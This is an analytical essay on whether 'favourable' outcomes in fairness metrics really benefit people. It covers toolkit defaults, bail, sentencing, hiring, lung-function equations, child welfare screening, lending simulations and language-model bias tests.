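Once a toolkit calculates a ratio, the user still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The exception was Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and had the most recorded downloads, about 390,000. The survey also describes a data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn, looked up the one in AIF360 and applied the four-fifths rule.

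The current Fairlearn guide still sets no pass mark. It calls the 80% threshold wrong in many scenarios and refers readers to Watkins and colleagues' paper. Fairlearn's ratio function divides the lowest group selection rate by the highest, so the user never names a privileged group but still has to know whether selection is a good or bad outcome.

In the guide's example, three groups have selection rates of 75%, 50% and 50%, which give a ratio of 0.67. Counting non-selection instead would give 0.50. Neither ratio identifies the group that is worse off, so a wrong outcome label can't make the function return the wrong group, but it can still mislead someone who then reads the separate rates.

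Aequitas is an auditing toolkit for data scientists and policymakers. When Watkins and colleagues examined it, the main example for its bias report treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including ratios of false positive rates. The example described this as in line with the 80% rule, a federal guideline that covers only selection rates. Users also have to choose which rates to test, and that choice depends on whether a high rate is good or bad.

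The other toolkits in the survey differed in how widely they applied the rule. The hiring company that built Audit-AI described the 0.80 ratio as a legal requirement and extended it to decisions outside employment. The software company H2O.ai acknowledged in a paper that the threshold may not be relevant to other measures. IBM's commercial monitoring product used the same polarity as its open-source toolkit. *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* treats positive outcomes as favourable and the privileged group as the reference.

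### The assistive and punitive rule

Aequitas popularized a rule for choosing among the dozens of metrics a toolkit may offer, which begins with what happens to a person the model flags. The use is assistive if the flag brings help, such as a visit from a social worker, and punitive if it brings a burden, such as the denial of bail.

The analyst next asks which mistake harms the person. If the flag brings help, it is a false negative, which leaves someone who needs help without it. If the flag brings a burden, it is a false positive, which burdens someone without cause. The analyst then compares how often each group suffers that mistake.

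Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, give this reasoning and apply the part about assistive programs. One of their projects was for Johnson County, Kansas, which wanted to offer mental health outreach to people at risk of going back to jail. The model predicted who would have a jail booking in the next year, and the county could contact 500 people. COMPAS makes a similar prediction, but here the flag was supposed to help, so the researchers compared recall (the true positive rate), which is the share of people with a need whom the program reaches.

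Recall and the false negative rate add up to 100%, but the ratio between two groups can be very different on each measure. Rodolfa and colleagues prefer recall because a small program misses nearly everyone who needs help. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups need help and a program reaches 100 in one group and 50 in the other. Recall is 10% in the first group and 5% in the second, a ratio of 2. The false negative rates are 90% and 95%, a ratio of 0.95. The program would be outside Aequitas's range of 0.8 to 1.25 on recall and well within it on false negatives, although a person in the second group has half the chance of getting help.

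Before any adjustment, the models that Rodolfa and colleagues chose for Johnson County had recall 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Setting a separate cut-off score for each racial group made recall nearly equal. The researchers made similar adjustments in three other projects, on housing inspection, school dropout and classroom fundraising. Across all four projects, the adjustments changed precision, the share of flagged cases that truly had the need, by no more than one percentage point.

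The housing project shows that the rule can't be applied until somebody has decided whose interests count. In San Jose, California, the model selected apartment buildings for safety inspections. An inspection helps tenants whose building is dangerous, but it can bring the landlord a citation and a repair bill. The researchers treated inspections as assistive, which was reasonable because the city's task was to protect occupants.

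Newer guidance for language models uses the same rule. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) presents a decision tree for choosing fairness metrics and a software library, LangFair. When a language model sorts people into categories, the user first decides whether groups should receive the positive label at equal rates, which might suit screening job applicants but not predicting disease. If not, the user compares groups on two kinds of false negative measure for assistive uses and two kinds of false positive measure for punitive ones. LangFair takes the absolute difference between groups, which is the same for recall and the false negative rate, while their ratios can differ. Bouchard's experiments cover text generation, so they don't test the classification branch of the tree.

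Each kind of mistake has two measures because an analyst can divide the same errors by different totals. The COMPAS counts show that the choice of total matters. For the assistive rows, suppose that a high score brought support and that everyone who would be rearrested needed it.

| Use | Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | False negative rate: low scores among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% | 0.59 | White defendants |
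| Assistive | False omission rate: new arrests among people with low scores | 35.0% | 28.8% | 1.21 | Black defendants |
| Punitive | False positive rate: high scores among people without a new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 | Black defendants |
| Punitive | False discovery rate: no new arrest among people with high scores | 37.0% | 40.9% | 0.91 | White defendants |

Within each use, the two recommended measures identify different groups as disadvantaged. They also differ on whether the gap matters, since the false omission and false discovery ratios fall inside Aequitas's range and the other two fall outside it. This can happen because the groups have different arrest rates, as in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

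Whether a flag helps or harms therefore determines which errors to count, but not whose experience to compare. Rodolfa and colleagues favor the false negative rate, or recall, in assistive programs because they care about how likely people who need help are to be missed. By similar reasoning, a defendant who would stay out of trouble has most reason to care about the false positive rate. The rule also assumes that a use is either assistive or punitive for everyone. This assumption can fail when agencies use the same score in opposite ways or when people don't want the help.

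### Polarity in tests of language models

Researchers who test language models can set polarity in the wording of a question, because they create the decisions themselves. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 decision scenarios, on matters such as loans and housing, that end in a yes-or-no question. "Yes" is always the good answer for the person concerned. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender, and compared the model's log odds of answering yes with its log odds for a 60-year-old white man.

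Tamkin and colleagues can average across scenarios because "yes" is the favourable answer in each one. If half the questions had asked whether to approve an application and half whether to reject one, a steady preference for one group would have raised its "yes" rate in some scenarios and lowered it in others, and the average could have been near zero. Because the scores use log odds, counting "no" instead of "yes" would only change their sign. With this method, they found that Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60.

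A test that includes only questions where yes is the good answer can't separate favoring a group from agreeing more readily when a question mentions that group. Let *g* be a model's preference for women in percentage points, and let *s* be its extra tendency to answer yes about women whatever the question. When yes is the good answer, the gap in yes answers between women and men is *g* + *s*. When yes is the bad answer, as in "Should the bank reject this application?", the gap is *s* − *g*. If the gaps were 6 and 2 points, *s* would be 4 and *g* would be 2, but the test would measure the preference as 6 points.

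Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, which asked models whether to invite each applicant to a phone screen, has the same weakness. Its results are still informative about employers who ask exactly that question, but they are weaker evidence about employers who ask a model which applicants to reject.

*BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of questions about social stereotypes that varies whether being named in the answer is unfavourable. Each item describes two people from different groups, for example an older and a younger man trying to book a taxi by phone. It then asks either a negative question, such as who struggled with the phone, or a non-negative one, such as who was comfortable with it. The model can name either person or answer that there isn't enough information. Some versions of an item include the information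 needed to answer the question, and others leave it out.

An answer counts as biased if it names the stereotyped person for a negative question or the other person for a non-negative one. The bias score is

s = 2 × (biased answers / answers that name a person) − 1.

A model that always names the older man gives a biased answer to half of the questions, so it scores zero. If it names the older man in 40 of 50 negative questions and the younger man in 30 of 50 non-negative ones, 70 of its 100 answers are biased and it scores 0.4. Asking both kinds of question therefore keeps a habit of naming one group from affecting the score, much as paired questions would cancel the effect of a habit of agreeing in the decision test. When the item leaves out the deciding fact, Parrish and colleagues multiply the score by the share of wrong answers, because a model that usually answers that it can't tell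 does less harm.

BBQ still has a group polarity, because it fixes in advance which group each stereotype targets, based on stereotypes documented in the United States. A model whose answers show the opposite bias gets a negative score, so the test can detect a reversal, but only in the pairs it covers. "Non-negative" is also a weaker label than "good", since being comfortable with a phone is hardly a benefit that someone receives. BBQ measures stereotyping in a model's answers, and a model could score zero on it while still approving fewer loans for one group.

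## Bail, hiring and risk flags: when the recorded benefit is a burden

A developer can quickly correct a wrong default in a toolkit if someone knows the right label. In courts, workplaces and public agencies, the right label is often hard to determine. The data may record only a step toward what people want, such as a grant of bail or a job offer, and what happens next depends on how much money they have or what other options they have. Two agencies may also attach opposite consequences to the same risk flag.

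### Bail without release

Money bail is a sum that a judge sets as the price of release before trial. A defendant can pay the full sum to the court, which returns it if he attends his hearings, or pay a bail bond company a nonrefundable fee, often 10% of the sum. If he can afford neither, he stays in jail even though the judge has granted bail.

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that machine-learning papers often describe "granted bail" as the positive decision, although many people cannot afford bail. With that label, someone who stays in jail because they cannot pay is counted as having received a benefit.

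In an invented example, a court hears 100 defendants from each of two groups, A and B. It grants bail to 80 people in A, of whom 40 can pay, and to 60 people in B, of whom 54 can pay.

| Outcome counted | Group A | Group B | Lower rate divided by higher | Group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail granted | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | B |
| Released | 40% | 54% | 0.74 | A |

Both ratios fail the four-fifths test, but they identify different groups as disadvantaged. A group's release rate is its grant rate multiplied by the share of those granted bail who can pay. That share is 50% in A and 90% in B, so B's release rate divided by A's is

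(60 / 80) × (90 / 50) = 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35.

An analyst who sees only the grants misses the second factor, which is larger and works in the opposite direction. Acting on the first factor alone would widen A's disadvantage. If the court raised B's grants to 80 and 90% could still pay, 72 people from B would go home, compared with 40 from A. The grant ratio would be 1, but the release ratio would fall from 0.74 to 0.56.

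Real courts hold many people in this position. The Vera Institute's *Incarceration's Front Door* (2015) reports that local US jails admit people 11.7 million times a year, almost 19 times as often as state and federal prisons. Three out of five people in jail are awaiting trial or another resolution of their cases, so the law presumes them innocent. That figure includes people who were denied bail, whom the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted separately in *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009*. In the 75 largest counties, 34% of felony defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended because they had not met the bail set for them, and only 4% because they had been denied bail. Nearly nine in ten of the detained defendants would therefore count as "granted bail". These figures are old, and some states have since changed their systems, including Illinois, which abolished money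 bail in 2023.

Being granted bail is a mild example of an outcome whose value varies between people within a single application. It helps only defendants who can pay. For those who can't, it could even be worse than a refusal where the law requires a full hearing before a judge denies bail but not before a judge sets an unaffordable amount.

An analyst can fix most of this problem by counting releases instead of grants of bail. Releases still differ in how good they are, since one defendant may go home the same afternoon while another waits a week for relatives to borrow the bond company's fee. The analyst could capture many of these differences by counting days in jail and money paid.

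### What pretrial data leave out

Bao and colleagues also describe a cruder mistake. Some experiments with equal opportunity treat a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would prefer, simply because its label in the data set is "positive". One of the co-authors noticed this several times while reviewing manuscripts for leading machine-learning conferences. The coding is backwards for every defendant, and reversing the label corrects it.

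Reversing a label does not help when the data never recorded the relevant fact. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a new offense before trial only if it releases him. In the example, an analyst could observe new arrests only among the 40 people released in A and the 54 released in B. Another 40 people in A were jailed because they couldn't pay. Suppose 30 of them would have committed no new offense. No error rate calculated from the observed outcomes would include these needless detentions. The people missing from the data are the poorest, so the error rates for A would describe its better-off members.

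The recorded outcomes are imperfect substitutes for what courts want to know. Arrest records differ from actual offending, and Bao and colleagues note that the gap varies with race because police patrol some places more heavily than others. In the COMPAS data, the two-year follow-up also includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, when pretrial release no longer applied.

Researchers often describe models of missed court appearances as predicting "flight risk", but most such data count any absence, whether the defendant left the state or couldn't get time off work. Surveys trace many absences to scheduling, work and transportation, which vary with race and class. A yes-or-no label also ignores the dates people did attend, so someone who came to nine hearings out of ten gets the same label as someone who disappeared after the first, though the two need different responses. Bao and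 colleagues mention text message reminders, transportation benefits and free childcare at court, none of which would do much to stop a defendant determined to escape. A flag for a likely absence could therefore help or harm a defendant, depending on whether the court responds with a bus pass or with jail.

The consequences of a high-risk rating already vary between courts, and so does the level of risk it represents. One study the paper cites found that the predicted chance of a new arrest for "high-risk" defendants ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. Under the guidelines for another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, courts should never use it to recommend detention. But when Cook County, Illinois, adopted it in 2015, the county recommended detention for defendants with the highest score. Judges can also ignore recommendations, and some studies suggest that they do so more often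 for Black defendants. Recording what the court did with each defendant would let an analyst check whether a label from one county still fits in another, but this would require data from the court as well as the tool.

### When people under sentence prefer jail

Before trial, release is better than jail for almost everyone. At sentencing, a tool may instead inform the choice between incarceration and a community sanction such as probation, which lets people live at home under supervision. Surveys of people under sentence have repeatedly found that some would rather be locked up, so the community sanction may not be the favourable outcome for everyone.

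*Racial Differences in Perceptions of the Severity of Sanctions* (Wood and May, 2003) reports a spring 2000 survey in which adults on probation in a northeast Indiana county compared prison with a range of alternatives. Black probationers rated every alternative as more punitive than white probationers did, and a higher percentage of them refused each one and chose prison. Among people willing to accept an alternative, white probationers would serve more of it to avoid prison than Black probationers would. Black probationers' greater worries included rules that were hard to follow and mistreatment by the officers who enforce them. Both make a person more likely to fail on probation and go to prison anyway.

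Later surveys mostly had similar results. *Would You Prefer Jail or Probation?* (Wodahl, Alarid and Bowman, 2022) reports a survey of people in jail in which white respondents preferred probation far more often than Black and Latino respondents. The paper also reviews earlier work, including a survey of Texas prisoners, many of whom said they would choose prison over probation, and a survey of Oklahoma prisoners, who rated electronic monitoring and intensive supervision as harsher than prison.

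Some researchers measure these preferences with an exchange rate, which is the longest period of an alternative that a person would serve to avoid a fixed time in prison. Someone who would accept at most 8 months of electronic monitoring to avoid 12 months in prison regards a month of monitoring as worse than a month in prison. *Predicting Offender-Generated Exchange Rates* collected these rates from 588 people serving community sentences. Men, Black people, older people and those who had been to prison were willing to serve less time on an alternative.

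A preference for prison need not mean that prison is pleasant or that these respondents have unusual tastes. The Safety and Justice Challenge (2021), an initiative to reduce jail populations, reports that people on probation have to follow 10 to 20 conditions on average, which are often vague and sometimes conflict. Only around 60% complete supervision successfully. Suppose, for illustration, that a month in prison has a cost of 1 and a month on probation a cost of 0.3. A defendant can choose 12 months in prison or 24 months on probation, with a probability *q* that he breaks a rule near the end and serves the 12 months anyway. Probation then has an expected cost of

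24 × 0.3 + 12q = 7.2 + 12q.

This exceeds the cost of prison, 12, when *q* is above 40%. If officers enforce the rules so that *q* is 30% in one group and 50% in another, the expected costs of probation are 10.8 and 13.2. Probation is then better than prison for the first group but worse for the second, even though everyone dislikes prison equally.

Differences in treatment may not explain the whole gap. *Of Race, Prison, and Perception* tested eight explanations with survey data from a large urban jail. Together they accounted for some but not all of the difference between Black and white respondents, and the study suggests that the rest is consistent with different views of how fair the justice system is. Responses also vary within each group. Irizarry, May and colleagues (2015), in *Mass Incarceration Through a Different Lens*, confirmed the racial gap but found that gender, parenthood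 and where people grew up affected Black and white respondents differently. A separate label for each racial group would therefore still be wrong for many people.

The officials most likely to label the data may also misjudge what probation is like. Moore, May and Wood compared the exchange rates of offenders, their supervising officers and criminal court judges, meaning how much of an alternative sanction each group equated with a given prison term. None of the three groups rated prison as the most severe sanction, but judges and officers rated the alternatives as significantly less severe than offenders did. A judge who codes probation as lenient has some reason to, but may underestimate how severe offenders find it.

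Probation can also improve people's lives. In *Beyond "pains" and "gains"*, a study of 162 people on probation, 55% said their health was better than before they started, 25% said it was about the same and 20% said it was worse. Among white respondents, 60% reported an improvement, compared with 50% of Black respondents. The study does not show how much of the improvement was due to probation. People often enter the system at a low point, such as during an addiction, and some would have recovered without supervision.

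The survey evidence is limited because most respondents were already under sentence and were answering questions about hypothetical choices. Someone who says he would choose prison might decide otherwise in front of a judge. Respondents also judged jail differently from prison. May, Applegate and Ruddell (2013), in *Going to Jail Sucks (And It Really Doesn't Matter Who You Ask)*, found that people regarded jail as more punitive than any sanction except death and boot camp. That finding supports treating pretrial release as favourable, since jail is the usual alternative.

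At sentencing, though, the surveys suggest that probation can be good for one defendant and bad for another within the same application. A more precise outcome variable that included revocations and time eventually served would capture some of the hidden burdens, but not how much each person minds constant supervision. An analyst could ask defendants which sentence they prefer, but if Black defendants prefer prison because probation officers treat them unfairly, coding prison as favourable for them would make that mistreatment look like an advantage.

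### Equal hiring rates and unequal jobs

Even in hiring, being selected is not always good for the person. Watkins and colleagues give the examples of underemployment among women, young people and racial minorities, exploitative conditions in lower-income countries, child labor and trafficking. They cite literature on each but discuss them together, although these examples pose different problems for a fairness test.

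Underemployment usually means that someone works fewer hours than they want or in a job below their skills. A nurse who can find work only as a cashier has lost something important, but she is probably better off with the job than without it, so the outcome is still good, though less good than it should be. In an exploitative job, an employer takes unfair advantage of a worker who may still prefer the job to unemployment. Trafficking differs from both because the recruiter uses force or deception, and the victim may be much worse off for having been selected.

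Unequal job quality is common enough to matter. In *What Explains Racial/Ethnic Inequality in Job Quality in the Service Sector?*, Storer, Schneider and Harknett (2020) studied hourly workers at large retail and food-service companies and found that non-white workers were more likely to have precarious schedules, including on-call shifts, last-minute cancellations and too few hours. Part of the gap arose because non-white workers were concentrated at companies with worse schedules, and another part was associated with having a manager of a different race. The racial gaps were larger among women than among men. A comparison of hiring rates would miss these gaps, since everyone in the study had already been hired.

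Suppose a warehouse company receives 100 applications each from groups M and N and hires 30 people from each group, so the ratio of hiring rates is 1. Of the 30 hired from M, 24 get permanent full-time jobs and 6 get on-call work. Of the 30 hired from N, 9 get full-time jobs and 21 get on-call work. Let a full-time job be worth 3 to the person who gets it.

| Value of on-call work | Total for group M | Total for group N |
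|---|---|---|
| +1 (better than the worker's alternative) | 78 | 48 |
| 0 (no better than the alternative) | 72 | 27 |
| −2 (worse than the alternative) | 60 | −15 |

In the first row, everyone gains from being hired, so the label is correct, but the measure is too coarse to show that N gains about 62% as much as M. Counting only full-time jobs would reveal the gap, because N's full-time hiring rate is 9% and M's is 24%. Pay, hours and the share of new employees still there after a year would add more detail.

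The last row is a true failure of polarity. On-call work might leave someone worse off if they have to pay for childcare on days when the employer cancels the shift, or if they gave up steadier work because the job was misleadingly described. Hiring then helps the company's full-time employees but harms its on-call ones. Separating the two kinds of job would solve most of the problem if on-call work were bad for everyone who did it. But a student might value the flexibility that costs a single parent money, and hiring data sets have no standard column that shows which of them the company hired.

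The four-fifths rule can flag the wrong group when a job offer leads to trafficking. Suppose a fraudulent recruiter accepts 60% of migrant applicants and 30% of local applicants for jobs that turn out to be forced labor. Dividing 30 by 60 gives 0.5, so the rule flags local applicants as disadvantaged, although they more often escaped forced labor. Acceptance is harmful for everyone in these data, so coding rejection as the favorable outcome would correct the error. In practice, the error would be hard to detect because a trafficker's records would look like an ordinary employer's.

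### Whether the power to refuse solves the problem

An obvious reply is that a hiring rate measures offers and people can turn down a bad offer. Let *b* be the value of a job to a person and *a* the value of their best alternative. If they know both values and can refuse freely, they will accept only when *b* is greater than *a*, so the benefit of receiving the offer is

max(b − a, 0).

The argument that a job offer never has negative value is convincing for an experienced engineer who already has a job and applies to several companies. She loses only the time it takes to decline an unwanted offer.

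The formula can make a bad job look like a large benefit to someone with few alternatives. Suppose the engineer's current job is worth 5 to her and the new one 6, so the offer is worth 1. A farm worker without savings faces eviction, which has a value of −10, and accepts a dangerous job with a value of −4, so the offer is worth 6 to him. The offer did improve his situation, as the formula implies, and taking it away would hurt him. But if an analyst used the formula to compare groups, the group with the worst alternatives would seem to benefit most from bad jobs. Whether an improvement on a terrible alternative counts as a benefit depends on the choice of baseline, on which theories of harm differ.

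The reply also assumes that refusing is free. In the United States, people who receive unemployment benefits can lose them if they turn down suitable work without good cause. If refusal has a cost *r*, the value of an offer becomes

max(b − a, −r).

Suppose a job with a long commute would leave someone 3 units worse off than continuing to search, and she would lose 2 units in benefits by refusing it. She refuses, and the offer leaves her 2 units worse off than a rejection would have. The offer's polarity depends on her benefit status, so the same offer can help one applicant and harm another.

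The formula fails altogether if people don't know what they are accepting or can't leave once they find out. A worker may accept a job because it sounds better than her alternative, then discover that it is worse. If she owes the recruiter money, or if her visa depends on the employer, quitting may leave her worse off than staying. Traffickers exploit these conditions, so being able to refuse a job protects people least when the job is most likely to harm them.

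A difference in acceptance rates doesn't show whether a group is disadvantaged. Suppose a company makes 30 job offers to each of two groups, and 27 people in one group accept but only 15 in the other. The second group might have received worse offers or had better alternatives, so an analyst would have to ask people why they declined. Bail is easier to interpret, because a defendant who is offered bail but stays in jail usually couldn't pay.

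### One lung test, two consequences

Being classified as impaired on a lung function test can have opposite effects. In the test, a patient breathes into a machine that measures how much air they can exhale. A doctor compares the result with the value an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years, widely used equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black people, so a Black patient needed a worse result to count as impaired.

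Suppose a patient can exhale 2.4 liters in one second. If the older equation predicts 3.0 liters, he reaches 80% of the expected value. If a race-neutral equation predicts 3.4 liters, he reaches only 71%. His lungs are the same, but the second equation is more likely to classify him as impaired.

Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated how the change to race-neutral equations could affect the US population. It could change how breathing impairment is classified for 12.5 million people and eligibility for certain occupations for 2.28 million. The number of people classified as having impairment without airway obstruction could rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could increase by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and decrease by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

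Being classified as impaired is financially good for a veteran seeking compensation, but it can mean losing the job for someone applying to be a firefighter. If an analyst coded "impaired" as the favourable outcome because the data came from a disability program, the change would look like progress for Black people. The same reclassifications would look like a new disadvantage if the analyst coded "impaired" as unfavourable because the data came from an employer. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, since Diao and colleagues found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, later disease and death about equally well.

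The same label can be good for a person in one use and bad in another, and measuring a separate outcome for each use largely solves this problem. A disability program can count payments, and an employer can count people cleared for work. No single variable would serve both, and a combined total could hide a large change in each. Some people would experience both effects, such as a veteran who receives a higher pension and then fails a fire department's medical exam. Being turned down for the job also protects him if the exam correctly showed that smoke would endanger him.

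### The same risk score as punishment or support

Risk scores in the justice system raise the same problem. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a program called "COMPAS + benefit", which gives cash to everyone whom COMPAS rates as likely to be arrested again. Given the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found, Black defendants who were not arrested again would be almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to receive money meant for people who were. Equalizing the rates would require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

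Long uses the case in a broader argument that unequal false positive rates, which can follow from different arrest rates, are not in themselves unfair. In Long's view, fairness depends on choosing cut-offs that give proper weight to what mistakes cost people. In a simple version, let TP, FP, TN and FN be the values of the four possible results, and let *p* be a person's chance of a new arrest. Acting on the flag is worthwhile when

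p > (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

Suppose correct decisions have a value of 0, jailing someone needlessly has a value of −6 and releasing someone who is arrested again has a value of −4. The cut-off for detention is then a 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%, chance of re-arrest. If needless detention is twice as harmful to members of one group, their cut-off rises to 12 / (12 + 4), or 75%. Long thinks detention may well be systematically worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify such a difference. If the flag instead brings job training, and training someone who didn't need it has a value of −1, the cut-off falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

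A reader could accept that a gap in false positive rates is harmless in the cash example but unfair when the flag sends people to jail, so the example does not settle the jail case. The formula is also simplified, as Long acknowledges. Needless detention may violate a defendant's rights, and it isn't obvious how to weigh that against the risk to other people.

Few agencies explicitly choose how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, observes that common software weights false positives and false negatives equally unless the user changes the setting. He also describes validation reports for two youth risk tools, in Minnesota and New York, that examine neither. An agency could therefore start using a detention score to assign mentoring without anyone reconsidering how harmful each kind of mistake is.

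Russell also qualifies the idea that supportive uses are harmless. Mentoring or help with finding work may benefit even someone who was unlikely to be arrested again, but he says this depends on how welcome and how restrictive the support is. A voluntary course on writing job applications has little downside, but a compulsory program that meets during working hours and penalizes missed sessions could make a participant lose his job. Both would count as assistive under the rule that divides uses into assistive and punitive, although the second may harm many of the people it is meant to help.

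Child welfare agencies have used this kind of prediction both to decide which families to investigate and to decide which to offer support. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a screening score to help decide whether to investigate. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. In 2020 the county introduced Hello Baby, which uses a separate but similar model to identify parents of newborns for an offer of support. Parents can decline, and the county has said it does not use the Hello Baby score in investigations.

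If a model of this kind flags families in one group twice as often as in another, the first group bears twice the burden of investigations but is also twice as likely to be offered free childcare. A column recording what the agency did after each flag can distinguish the two situations, so a better outcome variable fixes the problem caused by the change of use.

The same offer of support can be worth less to some families than to others. Nurses and social workers generally have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, so a parent may fear that accepting a home visit will lead to an investigation. One mother may be grateful for the visit, while another, who has had a child taken away before, may find it frightening even if she can refuse. Counting only the support that parents accept would exclude some unwanted offers, but a parent might accept an unwanted visit for fear of how refusing would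 look.

An investigation affects both a parent and a child, so it is also unclear whose benefit to count. One that finds serious abuse may save the child's life but be terrible for the parent, while one that finds nothing may frighten them both. Recording whether the agency found abuse would distinguish these cases, but a single investigation could still help the child and harm the parent. An analyst would have to report the effects on parents and children separately, or decide how much weight to give each.

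## Criteria based on welfare or preferences instead of a favourable label

Several researchers have proposed dropping the favourable label and measuring how a decision affects the person who receives it. Some use a welfare function, which assigns a value to each combination of a decision and a person's circumstances. Others compare what people would choose for themselves. Much of this work uses lending as its main example, because an approved loan can hurt the borrower.

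### How equal lending can hurt borrowers

A borrower who repays a loan usually ends up with a better credit score. One who defaults ends up with a worse score and may struggle to borrow again. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model around this difference. In their simulation a repaid loan raises a person's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. If *p* is the chance that a person repays, a loan changes their score on average by

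75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. Below that, approval is bad for the applicant on average, even though the data record it as the favourable outcome.

The bank has a higher break-even point, because a default costs it the money it lent while a repaid loan earns it only interest. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when *p* is above 80%. A bank that only maximizes profit will therefore turn away some people whom a loan would help, but its lending won't lower any group's average score. A fairness criterion can lower a group's average score if it leads the bank to lend to people who are likely to default.

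Suppose group A has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. On average, a loan raises the scores of the first subgroup by 52.5 points and the second by 7.5 points, and lowers the scores of the third by 60 points. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Loans to group A | Average change in score across the group |
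|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 70 | −6 |

Group B has 900 people, of whom 630 have a 90% chance of repaying and 270 have a 40% chance. Without a fairness criterion, the bank lends to 20% of A and 70% of B. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of both groups, and the most profitable share is 70%. At 60%, the bank would make 10 fewer bad loans in A but also 90 fewer good ones in B. The criterion meant to help A therefore turns an average gain of 10.5 points into a loss of 6.

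Equal opportunity harms A even more in this example. Lending to 70% of B reaches 84% of the people in B who would repay. To reach 84% of the people in A who would repay, the bank has to lend to about 78 people in A, which lowers A's average score by almost 11 points.

Liu and her co-authors prove that either criterion can harm the group it favors in this way, particularly when that group is a small part of the population. Either can also help, and a common rate of 40% would leave A better off than the bank's own policy does. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would without any constraint.

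Liu and colleagues' evidence from real scores is more limited than their theorems. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to simulate lending to Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither criterion lowered it. They assume that a refusal has no effect on an applicant, but acknowledge that this may not suit every use of the model. They also note that the criteria are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating a group's ability to repay.

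They suggest a more direct rule for a bank that wants to help group A. The bank could limit how much profit it will give up, then choose the lending rate that raises A's average score most within that limit. In the example, this would mean making 40 loans to A if the limit allowed it. Instead of a favourable label, the rule requires a good estimate of how a loan affects each kind of borrower.

### Equal chances of a good enough result

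Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, turn the same concern into a general criterion. They let *W* be the decision subject's welfare and τ the lowest level of welfare that counts as a good outcome. Their version of demographic parity is

P(W ≥ τ | A = a) = P(W ≥ τ | A = b).

The criterion becomes ordinary demographic parity when *W* is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one, and τ is 1. Blandin and Kash keep *W* and τ separate so that people can discuss how a decision affects someone separately from what level of welfare is acceptable. For example, two cities could both measure welfare by income but set different minimums.

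They also redefine who is qualified. Under ordinary equal opportunity, qualification depends on the outcome after the decision, which the decision may have influenced. In their version, a person is qualified if some available decision would have resulted in welfare of at least τ for that person and a cost to the decision-maker at or below a chosen limit.

In an invented example, a court hears 100 defendants from each of two groups. In each group, 60 would not reoffend whatever the court does, and 40 would reoffend only if released. In the first group, the court releases 45 of the 60 safe defendants and jails everyone else. Nobody reoffends, so all 100 look qualified, and 45% of them are released. In the second group, the court releases 36 safe defendants and 20 risky ones, who reoffend. The other 80 look qualified, and 36 of them, again 45%, are released.

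Ordinary equal opportunity holds exactly, yet the court released 75% of the safe defendants in the first group and only 60% of those in the second. Blandin and Kash would count the 60 safe defendants in each group as qualified, so their criterion reveals the gap. It is hard to apply because a court doesn't know what the people it jailed would have done if released.

### Testing the German credit experiment

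Blandin and Kash tried their version of demographic parity on the 1,000 German credit records, comparing men with women. They used a penalty of 1 for refusing a good credit risk, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for a correct decision. They tested four algorithms: a decision tree, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between two classes), and a version of each that first repairs the data with Feldman and colleagues' method.

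The support vector machines were more accurate than the decision trees and looked fairer by both the ratio of approval rates and the ratio of true positive rates. But the decision trees cost the lender less and looked fairer when compared by welfare. Blandin and Kash conclude that a lender who cares about cost doesn't have to trade it against fairness when choosing among these four models.

That conclusion depends heavily on how they defined welfare. They assumed that applicants and the lender have the same incentives, so they defined the applicant's welfare as the negative of the lender's cost. They set τ to −1.

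| What happens | W | Counts as a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant gets a loan and repays it | 0 | Yes |
| The lender refuses someone who would have defaulted | 0 | Yes |
| The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | −1 | Yes |
| The applicant gets a loan and defaults | −5 | No |

Because only a default counts as a bad outcome, a lender that rejects every applicant counts as serving 100% of both groups well and gets a perfect fairness score of 1. Ordinary demographic parity has a similar weakness, since two approval rates of zero are equal, but an auditor would at least see from those rates that nobody got a loan.

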